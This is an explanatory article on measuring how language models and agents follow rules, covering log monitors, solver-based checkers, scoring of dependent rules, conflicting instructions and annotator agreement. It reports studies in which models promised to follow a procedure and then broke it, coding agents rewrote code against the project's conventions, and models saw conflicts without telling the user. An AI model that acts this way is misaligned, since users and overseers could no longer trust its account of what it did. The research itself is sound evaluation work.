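A very simple program called a deterministic finite automaton can check some rules. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. An automaton for the 80-word limit needs 82 states, one for each count from 0 to 80 and one for "too long". The lookup rule, applied to a single order, needs three states: "no lookup yet", "looked up" and "rule broken".

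Laufer and Kleinberg (2025), in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, use automata to define what it means for a model, and not just one of its replies, to match a rule. A language model assigns a probability to every way a text could continue. Their definition compares these probabilities after different beginnings. A model "(ε, δ)-matches" an automaton if it meets two conditions:

- After any two beginnings that leave the automaton in the same state, the model behaves almost the same way. Its probabilities may differ by at most a small amount, ε.
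- After two beginnings that leave the automaton in different states, the model's behaviour differs clearly. For the continuations that the rule allows after one beginning but not after the other, the probabilities must differ by at least δ.

If the shop's assistant has not looked up an order, the condition about equal states means it should be about equally unlikely to promise a refund however the customer words the request. A successful lookup should clearly change that probability under the condition about different states.

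The definition builds on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about the languages that finite automata can recognise. Two beginnings can share a state exactly when the same continuations are acceptable after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had already used the theorem to test whether generative models recover the structure behind their data, in settings such as navigation and games.

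Matching an automaton is different from complying with a rule. An assistant that never promises refunds never breaks the lookup rule, but it doesn't match the automaton, because a lookup doesn't change its behaviour. Matching is closer to following a rule, since it requires the model's behaviour to depend on the same things as the rule.

The shop could not apply the definition directly to whole conversations. A customer with a broken kettle and one with a late parcel may both be in the "no lookup yet" state but should get very different replies, so the shop would have to compare only the events that matter to the rule. It would also need the model's probabilities, or many sampled replies from which to estimate them. Laufer and Kleinberg ran their experiments on models that they trained on artificial languages, where these difficulties are smaller.

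### Monitors for action logs

An automaton can read events as easily as words, so the same approach works for action logs. This Python function is a monitor for the shop's rule 5, which requires the assistant to look up the order before promising a refund:

```python
def check_lookup_rule(log):
    looked_up = set()
    rule_applied = False
    for event in log:                    # in order of time
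        if event.kind == "lookup_succeeded":
            looked_up.add(event.order)
        elif event.kind == "refund_promised":
            rule_applied = True
            if event.order not in looked_up:
                return "broken", event
    if rule_applied:
        return "followed", None
    return "did not apply", None
```

In the shop's example, the monitor reaches the promise before any lookup, so it returns "broken" together with the promise. The later lookup does not change this result. A failed lookup, or a lookup of a different order, would not count either. If the assistant promises nothing, the monitor reports that the rule did not apply. Because the monitor checks only one rule, a reported violation also identifies which rule was broken.

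The function is short because it relies on the log to label every promise of a refund. If the assistant makes promises in ordinary messages, a person or a grader has to find and label them first, and the monitor is only as accurate as those labels.

Another approach is to check only the final outcome, regardless of the order of events. The 2024 test tau-bench gives customer-service agents a set of policies and simulated customers, then compares the database at the end of each conversation with the state it should be in. This comparison takes little computation and allows the agent to reach the right result in any reasonable way, but it cannot reliably detect a broken rule about procedure. If an order qualifies for a refund, the final database is the same whether the agent looked up the order before or after promising the money.

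When the final state is wrong, the comparison doesn't show which policy the agent broke. Suppose the database contains a refund for a 45-day-old order, which is past the 30-day limit. The agent may have skipped the lookup, looked up the wrong order, or seen the correct date and ignored the limit. All three mistakes leave the same entry in the database, so telling them apart requires the log.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, used logs to check instructions about how to do a task. In one task, the user tells the assistant to open each file individually with a reading tool, without scripts or other agents. The assistant agrees, and then handles all fifty files in a single batched call. Shin measures the difference between words and actions as

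compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model agrees − share in which it complies.

Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the instruction in all ten sessions but broke it every time. Under default conditions, the six models tested complied in none of their 60 sessions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

Compliance depended heavily on the task. Models kept an audit trail as instructed 97% of the time, but masked personal data as instructed only 4% of the time. When Shin removed the tools that let a model delegate file reading, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. Some of that rise is automatic because a model without the forbidden tools has fewer ways to break the instruction.

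Nine people who read only the models' text were bad at telling what had happened. Their kappa was 0.13, barely above chance, and they correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin argues that no reader could ever detect the gap from text alone, based on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no analysis of a text can extract more information about the model's actions than the text contains. But the theorem doesn't establish how much information the text contains. Shin planted errors in the files to test whether models had read them, and if a summary overlooks one, anyone with the files could take that as a clue that the model hadn't. The experiment with human readers supports the weaker conclusion that text is a poor substitute for the log.

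Shin also surveyed about 75 earlier benchmarks and concluded that none measured whether a model followed a procedure the user had set. LogicIFGen comes close to measuring this by counting intermediate steps, but it counts them in a model's written working, not in its use of tools.

### Combining code checks with graders

Most system prompts mix rules that code can check with rules that need a reader. The system that Su and colleagues built, NSVIF, handles both. It takes an instruction and an output, and works in four steps:

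1. A language model lists the rules in the instruction and writes a logical formula that states how they combine.
2. For each rule, the model decides whether code can check it or whether it requires interpretation.
3. If code can check the rule, the model writes a Python program to do so. If the program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it, after which NSVIF uses a grader instead. For a rule that requires interpretation, the model writes a short prompt for a grader from the start.
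4. Z3, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, combines the verdicts. It returns "sat" if the output satisfies the formula and "unsat" if it does not. NSVIF adds an explanation that names the rules the output broke.

For the shop's six rules, the formula would look like this, where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then":

short ∧ greeting ∧ (angry → apology) ∧ (refund request → limit stated) ∧ (promise → earlier lookup) ∧ warm

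The shop would have to include the customer's message with the instruction, since two of the conditions depend on it. NSVIF also has no access to the action log. It does accept checkers that users write themselves, so the shop could supply the log monitor. The pieces would then probably get these verdicts:

| Piece of the formula | Checker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Python word count | False (92 words) |
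| Greeting | Grader | True |
| Angry; apology | Grader | True; false |
| Refund request; limit stated | Grader | True; true |
| Promise; earlier lookup | The shop's log monitor | True; false |
| Warm | Grader | Uncertain |

The word count alone is enough for Z3 to return "unsat". The doubtful verdict on warmth cannot change that result, but if the grader decides that the reply is effusive, the shop will see four broken rules instead of three. NSVIF also cannot treat one rule as more important than another, which matters when rules conflict, as the greeting and apology rules do.

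To test NSVIF, Su and colleagues built VIFBENCH, a set of 820 writing instructions with outputs. In 391 cases the output follows the whole instruction, and in 429 it breaks at least one rule. They compared NSVIF with several graders, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

| Checker | Violations missed (of 429) | False alarms (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grader with two examples | 347 | 2 |
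| Grader with an automatically improved prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Three graders that debate | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF with graders in place of code | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 |

The plain grader approved four out of five outputs that broke a rule. Many of these had the right tone and topic but the wrong number of words, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. Splitting the instruction into rules and combining the verdicts with Z3 cut the missed violations from 347 to 81 without checking code, and adding the code cut them to 23.

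Su and colleagues summarise these results as an F1 of 94.8% for NSVIF and 69.1% for the plain grader. They count compliant outputs as positives, which inflates the score of a grader that approves almost everything. If violations are counted as positives instead, the same results give an F1 of 95% for NSVIF and only 32% for the plain grader.

NSVIF's advantage may be smaller with better graders. When NSVIF and the plain grader both used DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, the plain grader's F1 rose to 76.9% and NSVIF's was 83.9%, a difference of seven points instead of nearly 26. VIFBENCH also suits NSVIF well, because code can check eight of its ten types of rule. Su and colleagues chose the other two, tone and topic, because they are the least subjective, so VIFBENCH doesn't test how well graders judge more subjective rules.

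The checking code itself seldom caused NSVIF's mistakes. In all 23 missed violations, GPT-4.1 altered the output while passing it to the checker, and the program correctly approved the altered text. Of the 18 false alarms, 12 came from graders misjudging tone or topic, four came from rules for which NSVIF could not produce working code and used a grader instead, and one came from the model adding a rule that the instruction did not contain. The shop could prevent the alterations by using ordinary software, rather than a model, to copy the reply to the checker.

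The generated code was a much bigger problem with a weak model. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, put rules into the wrong category in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it treated topic as something code could check, and wrote a program that looked for the word "education" in a text that was supposed to be about education. An essay on schools and teachers could fail that test, and a cookery article that mentioned education once would pass. NSVIF did worse than the plain grader with this model.

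Naming the broken rule also helped GPT-4.1 correct its work. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that the model had failed to follow and gave it NSVIF's explanations. The model then produced a compliant output for all nine in fewer than five rounds. When they told it only that the output was wrong, it still had not fixed three of the nine after 15 rounds. Nine cases are few, but the result makes sense, because a text is easier to fix when the writer knows, for example, that it is 12 words too long.

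### Rules that the tests leave out

Each of these tests includes only rules that its makers could check, which affects what the scores mean. Mu and colleagues at first included games such as Hangman, in which the right response depends on earlier moves. Models lost track of the game even when the user cooperated, so the final test has only rules that depend on the user's latest message. The shop's lookup rule could not appear in it, because that rule depends on what the assistant has already done.

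For IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues collected requirements that people had tried with models, wrote some of their own, and kept the ones that were easy to check in Python. They acknowledge that some of the resulting requirements look contrived (one is a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions) and that many requirements in real use have no easily verified answer.

A model that scores high on rules that code can check may not follow other rules as well. The career-advice chatbot that Nepal and colleagues audited kept to its length limit in most replies, but often praised users despite an instruction not to be overly agreeable. Training could widen this gap, since rewards are easy to produce for rules that code can check. That is one reason to test the other rules separately, even if the checks are less reliable. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* does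 this with a third test, FollowBench, which includes rules about style and situation and relies on a language model to judge the replies.

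## How rules depend on and conflict with one another

When the shop's assistant greeted an angry customer, it broke the apology rule by following the greeting rule. A list that marks the greeting rule as followed and the apology rule as broken doesn't show that following the first meant breaking the second.

### How two rules can be related

Suppose the shop adds a seventh rule: "If the order is less than 30 days old, promise a refund." The lookup rule (rule 5) applies only when the assistant promises a refund, so following rule 7 makes rule 5 apply. Rule 7 also depends on rule 5, because the assistant has to look up the order to know its age. An assistant that skips the lookup may still promise a refund for an order that happens to qualify, and the checker then has to decide whether that counts as following rule 7.

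One rule can also be an exception to another. The shop may have meant the assistant to greet everyone except angry customers, who get an apology instead. The prompt doesn't say so, but many people would read a specific rule next to a general one this way. On this reading, the greeting rule did not apply to the angry customer, so the assistant gets no credit for its "hello".

The greeting, the apology, the refund limit and any warmth all use up some of the 80 words allowed. A reply can follow all of these rules, but each one makes the others harder to follow. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls this a soft conflict. One of its examples is writing at least 300 words without repeating any. In a hard conflict, no output can follow both rules.

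The greeting and apology rules are in hard conflict if the checker takes "open with" to mean the first word, since "Hello" and "Sorry" cannot both come first. If it means the first sentence, "Hello Ana, I'm sorry your kettle arrived broken" follows both rules. Even on the strict reading, the rules conflict only when the customer is angry, so a shop that tests its assistant only with polite messages will miss the problem.

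*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) describes two rules in the system prompt of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. One requires the agent to explain itself in one sentence before every tool call. The other requires it to keep its output under three lines and avoid "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason considers it impossible to follow both rules in any task that takes several tool calls. That is true if the three-line limit covers the whole task. If the limit covers each message separately, a short explanation fits, but it is still unclear which explanations count as mechanical.

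### Minimal conflicting sets

A set of rules is a minimal conflicting set if, in some case, no reply can follow all of them, but a reply could follow the rest if any one rule were removed. On the strict reading, the greeting and apology rules form such a set whenever the customer is angry.

Three or more rules can conflict even when no two of them do. Suppose the shop's lawyers write a fixed 40-word apology and a fixed 45-word statement of the refund limit. A reply to an angry customer who wants a refund then needs at least 85 words, five over the limit. A reply can follow any two of the length, apology and refund rules but not all three, so checking the rules in pairs would miss the conflict. Checking larger groups soon becomes a lot of work. Six rules have 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, while 56 rules have 1,540 pairs and 27,720 groups of three.

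If the assistant sends the 85-word reply, a word counter will correctly show that it broke the length limit, but the cause is a conflict among three rules. The assistant could instead have left out the apology or the refund limit and broken a different rule, and the shop could fix the prompt by relaxing any of the three. Blaming one rule is arbitrary unless the shop has said which matters most. Over many replies, the assistant might sometimes break each of the three rules, and this single conflict would look like general carelessness.

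Z3, the logic solver that the NSVIF checker uses to combine its verdicts, can also search for sets of rules that conflict. Someone must first write the rules as formulas, which means deciding what a phrase such as "open with" means. Experiments that remove rules can show whether a conflict affects the model's behaviour.

### Scoring rules that depend on other rules

In 2024, Wen, Ke and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that combine requirements in different ways. It has four types of composition:

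- **Single:** one requirement.
- **And:** several requirements that the output must meet together, such as a summary in bullet points of at most 100 words.
- **Chain:** several tasks in a fixed order, each with its own requirements.
- **Selection:** a choice between branches. For example, the model must describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't.

Each type can contain others, so a branch may lead to a further choice. A grader or a small program answers a yes-or-no question about each requirement. A "no" then spreads to every question that depends on it:

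final verdict = own verdict ∧ verdicts on everything it depends on

Suppose a conditional instruction requires a model to describe the *Mona Lisa* in Chinese. If the model describes it in English, it has followed the wrong branch, and all the requirements of the Chinese branch count as failed. When tasks form a chain, failing one task also fails the tasks after it.

Suppose the shop checks whether the assistant looked up the order first, whether it was right to promise the refund and whether it gave the correct payment date. The lookup came too late, but the other two answers are yes. A plain average gives two out of three, while ComplexBench's method gives zero because it also fails the two checks that depend on the lookup. Zero may be a fair grade for a reply based on a guess, but a shop that wants to know what to fix also needs the original verdicts.

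Wen and colleagues tested the method on 500 pairs of responses that people had also compared. The scores matched people's preferences for 61.4% of the pairs, against 57.4% without the dependency step, a difference of 20 pairs. The best model at the time, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, scored 88% on "and" instructions but only about 77% on chains and selections. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a single error lowers the score more when other requirements depend on it.

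A model can also choose the right branch by luck. In two-way choices, the instruction writers had put the correct branch first about 70% of the time, so Wen and colleagues added versions in which each of the other branches was correct. When GPT-4 had to get every version of a nested choice right, it succeeded only 14.9% of the time. Current models would probably do much better, but testing both sides of a condition is still a good way to check whether a model responds to it.

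Dependencies also matter in training. Developers often reward a model by adding up a grader's scores on a rubric, a short written statement of what a good response must do in one case. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that this can produce "false credit", where a response is rewarded or penalised for a criterion that should not count. For example, a response might earn points for using evidence when its facts are wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical caveat when it gave no medical advice.

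Their remedy is to discount such points. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the formula is

q = p × (s + (1 − s) × λ)

where p is the grader's probability that the response meets the criterion, s is the probability that it meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that switch a criterion on. Suppose the shop's grader is 90% sure that the assistant was right to promise a refund, but only 10% sure that it looked up the order first. With a strong prerequisite, the promise counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25 instead of 0.9.

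Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each kind of reward. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 72.6 on three tests when trained with discounting, 66.4 with plain sums, and 64.0 with a strict cut-off much like ComplexBench's. Removing all the dependent credit was therefore worse than ignoring the dependencies. They attribute this to grader mistakes, because one wrong "no" removes valid credit for everything that depends on it. This result comes from training small models, so it doesn't show that the cut-off gives worse verdicts on finished replies, where Wen and colleagues found that it helped.

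### Order and priority in coding tasks

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents follow linked rules. Its 358 tasks come from real software projects, and each includes constraints such as editing only certain files or reproducing a bug before fixing it. In total, there are 2,836 single constraints and 600 relations between them. An AND relation passes if the agent follows all the linked constraints. A THEN relation also requires the agent to follow them in the right order. A PRIORITY relation links two conflicting constraints and passes if the agent upholds the more important one, even if it breaks the other.

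Claude Opus 4.8 running in Cline performed best of 19 combinations of model and agent software. It followed 70.1% of the single constraints and 63.7% of the relations, but it passed every check in only 19.0% of the tasks. Agents had the most trouble with ordering, passing an average of 46.7% of THEN relations, compared with 58.1% of AND relations and 64.0% of PRIORITY relations. PRIORITY relations may have been easiest because they require the agent to follow only one of two constraints.

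Compliance with THEN relations may be lower than 46.7%, because Zhu and colleagues' grader sometimes accepted two steps in the wrong order as long as the agent had done both. They found this when they compared the grader with five engineers. In the shop's case, such a grader might accept a lookup that came after the promise.

The 19.0% figure, on the other hand, probably understates how well the best agent did. If the agent gives up a less important constraint as instructed, it passes the PRIORITY relation but fails the constraint it gave up, and so fails the whole task. Some tasks may also be impossible to pass. Five engineers judged 94% of the constraints in 50 tasks feasible. A task has about eight constraints on average, so if the other 6% are scattered at random, roughly four tasks in ten contain at least one constraint that the agent could not meet without blocking the work.

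The engineers judged each constraint separately, so they could not rule out conflicts between constraints that were each feasible alone. Agents finished about as many tasks with the constraints as without them, but this doesn't show that the constraints were compatible, because an agent can finish a task while ignoring a constraint.

### The arithmetic of many rules

If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all ten in about 60% of its replies, the same figure as for ten greetings in a row. Longer lists need far higher rates for each rule:

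| Number of rules | All followed, at 95% per rule | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 94% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% | 92% |
| 500 | Almost never | 0.7% | 61% |

Lists of this length are common. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built on instructions for agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each.

Failures are rarely independent. If a model follows each of ten rules in 95% of its replies, the share of replies that follow all ten could be anything from 50%, if no two failures fall in the same reply, to 95%, if the failures always fall in the same replies. Conflicts between rules lower this share, because following one rule means breaking another. Difficult cases raise it, because a long and confusing message may lead a model to break several rules at once.

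The ANCHOR results show this second effect. Claude Opus 4.8 passed every check in 19.0% of tasks. If it had followed each of eight constraints independently 70.1% of the time, it would have followed all eight in about 6% of tasks. Some of the difference comes from tasks with fewer constraints, but the difference also suggests that failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that every rule is equally easy. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues tested GPT-4o on one rule at a time. It always followed the rules to include a title and to avoid commas, but it followed one kind of character-count rule only 62% of the time. It can therefore follow every rule in a list that includes that one at most 62% of the time, unless the other rules make it easier.

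A third problem is that models usually follow each rule less often as the list grows. Elder and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, followed 88% of its rules when it had two and 66% when it had ten. They attribute part of the drop to soft conflicts between rules. To score these conflicts, they measured how often the model failed to follow both rules in each pair, added up the rates for all pairs in the list, and divided by the number of rules. The average score rose from 0.24 for two rules to 2.03 for ten.

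That rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of ten rules has 45 pairs instead of one. The failure rate per pair stayed at about 0.23. A model that follows each of two unrelated rules 88% of the time would fail at the same rate without any conflict between them. Soft conflicts may still contribute, since each rule in a list of ten could conflict with nine others, but the score does not distinguish them from ordinary difficulty.

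Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with IFScale, which tells a model to write a business report that includes up to 500 given keywords. With 500 keywords, the best of 20 models included 68% and left out about 160. The model has to keep track of all the keywords and find room for them, but contradictions don't explain the omissions, because any two keywords can appear in the same report.

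Models have improved since. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, describes a 2026 rerun of IFScale in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The rerun found the improvement stated in the title.

Following every rule on a long list is still hard. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, with between 10 and 160 rules of several types, such as word ranges, forbidden words and fixed closing text. At 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any of its 160 replies. This is compatible with Arize's result, because a model can follow nearly all of its rules and still almost never produce a perfect reply. If a model followed each of the 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, only two or three of its 160 replies would be expected to be perfect. A model would also have had no perfect replies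 if it always broke one particular rule.

### Conflicts in real instruction files

Researchers put together the rule lists in these tests. The lists that companies and programmers actually use grow over time, often with several authors. Both these lists and developers' published rulebooks can contain contradictions.

Mason examined the February 2026 system prompt of Claude Code, which was 1,490 lines long. He divided it into 56 blocks, compared blocks that covered related topics, and found 21 patterns of interference. Only four are contradictions, and all four involve TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list. One part of the prompt said to "ALWAYS" use it, and the instructions for saving and submitting code said to "NEVER" use it. Mason concludes that the agent had to break one instruction or the other. A reader could instead treat the ban as an exception for those two activities, as with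 the apology rule, in which case the agent could follow both instructions.

Thirteen of the other patterns were repetitions. For example, the rule to read a file before editing it appeared in three places in slightly different words. The versions agreed, but they could contradict each other if somebody changed only one. Two more patterns left it unclear which instruction had priority. The last two were hidden dependencies. In one, the agent's planning mode restricted the file-editing tools while a general rule banned the command line for file operations, so the agent had no permitted way to change a file.

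Mason did the labelling alone and studied the text of the prompt, not the agent's behaviour. The 21 patterns are therefore places where the prompt could cause trouble, and the study doesn't show that Claude Code ever went wrong because of them. They come from one version of one prompt, which Anthropic has since reorganised.

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, looked for contradictions in the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects. A small Gemini model flagged 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 of them, a precision of 57%. In one confirmed case, the file told the agent to put new components in the folder `packages/ui/components` and, further down, to create them in `packages/components`. Nobody checked the 72 files that the model passed, so the true number may be higher than 16. About 81% of the files with contradictions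 had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all the files. This makes sense, since a longer file has more pairs of rules that can clash.

A rule can also conflict with the project it describes. When a team changes its code but not its instruction file, the file goes stale. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of instruction files had never changed after they were created. To see how agents handle a stale file, Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file required one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might require `print` for messages while every module used a logging system.

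Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. They followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file, while Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of them.

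A checker that compared the new code with the instruction file would have reported high compliance, although the agents were writing code that no longer fitted the project. Whether they behaved correctly depends on whether the file or the code has priority. Xu and Wu settled this by adding a sentence to the user's instruction file that told agents to follow the existing code where the two disagree. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. But in all 40 projects, the file was the outdated source. If a project's code had departed from a rule the team still wanted, the same sentence would probably lead agents to copy the violations.

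### Finding conflicts by reading

Conflicts between rules would be easier to find before a model is in use if another model could detect them by reading the rules. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 instructions for tasks such as writing an email. They added a requirement that contradicted an earlier one, such as at least ten sentences instead of exactly five, and asked models whether the instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average F1 of 91.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

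The conflicts in this test are easier than many real ones, because He and colleagues had people revise any that were open to interpretation. For example, "150–200 words" and "the email must be brief" did not count as a conflict, because "brief" has no fixed limit. The shop's greeting and apology rules would not count either until somebody defined "open with".

Models that can detect a conflict often don't mention it while doing the task. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the email or story without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user most often, in 45% of cases. Telling models to look for conflicts first helped, but GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 40% of the instructions without a conflict, as well as 96% of those with one.

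When a model didn't raise the conflict, it was more likely to follow requirements that came later in the instruction. If this also holds for the shop's assistant, swapping the greeting and apology rules in the prompt could change which one it breaks.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) describes a conflict that was hard to find by reading the rules. Mitsui gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 a list of twelve rules for writing small programs. One rule said to preserve the type of a number, so a function given a decimal should return a decimal. Another said to reject invalid input, including "type violations". With only the first rule, both models wrote a function that turned 3.5 into 29.75, as Mitsui wanted. With all twelve, both wrote a function that rejected 3.5 because it was not a whole number. Removing the rule about invalid input restored the right answer, but removing any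 one of the other ten did not.

Mitsui then showed each model the rules and asked which ones conflicted with the rule about number types. Neither model named the rule about invalid input in five attempts. This test covered only one conflict, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Of eleven pairs of rules that Mitsui had written to oppose each other, one model found nine and the other found five.

The models' answers were arguably a reasonable reading of the text. If a decimal is valid input, it is not a type violation, and the two rules are compatible. The rules conflicted only because the same models treated decimals as type violations when writing the program. Checking the wording cannot reliably predict which reading a model will adopt when it carries out the task.

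Rules that appear to conflict can also be harmless. Mitsui added rules written to oppose earlier decisions, and only three of 51 combinations of task and model went wrong as a result. The tasks were small and shared no code, so conflicts may cause more failures in larger projects. A shop can run a similar test by keeping a few example conversations, including one with an angry customer who wants a refund, and rerunning them whenever somebody edits the prompt.

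## Manual analysis and how far readers agree

Code cannot check most of the shop's rules, and reading the prompt does not show how a model will apply it. Somebody therefore has to read what the model did. Researchers also treat careful human readers' verdicts as the correct answers when they test graders, so it matters how people reach those verdicts and how often they agree.

### How a person finds the broken rule

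The reader first splits the prompt into rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of coding agents' instruction files, counts a sentence as an instruction only if it is stated directly and describes something an agent can do while changing software. That excludes sample code and descriptions of the project. The count of broken rules depends on where the reader splits the text. The shop's rule about warmth could be one rule or two, since a reply can fail by being cold or effusive.

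Next, the reader decides which rules applied and marks the evidence for each verdict. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of safety decisions about requests that include images, readers receive all the rules, record which one applies, and mark the exact characters or the part of the image that supports their verdict. For the shop's lookup rule, the evidence would be two lines of the log, the promise and the later lookup. When an apology is missing, the reader can't mark it and has to cite the opening words that appear instead.

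A second reader then repeats the work without seeing the first reader's verdicts. For disputed cases, *Guarding with Judgment* also has a senior reader and a language model each propose a verdict. Three people who did not label the case vote on the two proposals without knowing which one is the senior reader's, so they can't just defer to that reader.

Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "Third kettle, third crack. Refund, please." The assistant greets the customer and states the 30-day limit in its last sentence. One reader reports that the limit is missing, but withdraws this verdict when a colleague points to the last sentence. The two readers also disagree about whether the customer is angry, and so about whether the apology rule applied. Both have read the whole message, and neither changes their mind. The shop can settle this disagreement by adding to the rule that a customer who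 reports a repeated fault counts as angry. It should then test the new wording on fresh transcripts, because the readers might agree on the old ones only because they remember their discussion.

Nepal and colleagues followed this procedure for the career-advice chatbot. Two people labelled the same 40 turns, revised their written definitions where they had disagreed, and then labelled 200 new turns. Kappa was at least 0.65 for ten of the twelve features they recorded. It was lowest for challenges to the user, which were the hardest to judge. A turn counted as a challenge only if the chatbot itself expressed doubt, so asking a worried user to say more did not count.

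### The cost of reading

Published analyses of agents' failures show roughly how long such reading takes. Most sort failures into types instead of matching them to the rules in a prompt, but the work is similar. For *TRAIL* (2025), readers went through agents' logs step by step and recorded the location, type, evidence and impact of each error. Annotating one log took 30 to 40 minutes, and each of four rounds of checking took another 20, for a total of about two hours. The checkers changed just over 5% of the steps they reviewed. *TRAIL* treats this as a sign of high agreement, but it is weaker evidence than two independent readings because people who start from somebody else's label may accept it too easily.

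*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) took about 620 person-hours for its main stage. Its four readers had to agree on the type of failure and, for interactive tools, on the step where the decisive failure appeared.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) analyses 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Reading them at two hours each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels and cite evidence. Two people then read each complete log, checked the evidence and decided every label independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across labels. Some of that agreement may come from the draft, since both readers started from it.

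Agreement is often much lower at first. The readers for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) began with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because of borderline cases and inconsistent interpretations of narrow categories. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research, reports a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds. Its readers found it easier to agree on failures that leave concrete traces, such as a report that contradicts the code, than on failures of judgement. The 0.85 comes from readers who had trained together on revised definitions, and newcomers with only the original wording would probably agree less.

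### What developers ask when a prompt misbehaves

The people who maintain prompts seldom have time for such procedures. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, interviewed 16 developers, watched eight at work and collected survey answers from 50, including those eight. They compiled 50 questions that developers ask when changing a prompt, six of which concern the cause of a fault:

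| Question | Arises often | Help from a tool would be valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt might be the cause? | 88% | 85% |
| Which part of an edit might have caused this version's behaviour? | 67% | 90% |
| Which part of an edit might explain why two versions behave differently? | 83% | 86% |
| What reason does the model give? | 29% | 73% |
| Which part of the source code might be the cause? | 83% | 70% |
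| Which part of the example, context or input might be the cause? | 58% | 75% |

The percentages overstate how common the questions are among all 50 developers, because developers rated a question only if they had already called the broader task frequent or worth supporting. The developers Liang and colleagues observed or interviewed mostly looked for the cause by rereading the prompt or recalling what it contained.

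The cause may lie outside the prompt because a program usually combines the fixed instructions with data before sending them to the model. One developer's game-playing agent failed because the code included hidden levels in its description of the game. Rewording the instructions would not have removed them. Another developer spent more than 55 minutes of an observed session exploring the code that assembled a coding agent's prompt. The shop could have a similar fault if its software inserted the date of a customer's latest order instead of the disputed one. The assistant would then apply the 30-day limit correctly to the wrong date, and a reader who saw only the rules and the reply might blame the refund rule.

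Developers also lose track of their edits. One kept notes and results by hand in a spreadsheet and said this would be "insane" with 100 versions. Another remembered roughly what had changed but not the exact words. Only two participants could retrieve the reason for an earlier change, one from a spreadsheet and the other from memory. None of the 72 tools that Liang and colleagues reviewed, some of them in October 2026, recorded such reasons.

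These gaps can cause errors in localisation. If the shop reworded its apology rule on Tuesday, a reader who checks Monday's replies against the current prompt will judge them by a rule the assistant had not yet been given. The shop can avoid this by storing the full prompt, including inserted data, and the model's name with every log.

### Measuring disagreement with a panel of models

Human reading is slow, so most studies of agreement cover only a few hundred cases. To measure disagreement on a much larger scale, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used language models as readers in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They took 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models and reworded each as a rule about a single response. Five open models then judged whether replies in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, complied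 with each rule.

He and colleagues measured disagreement as entropy. With two possible verdicts, the formula is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

where p is the share of readers who answer "yes" and q is the share who answer "no". Entropy is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

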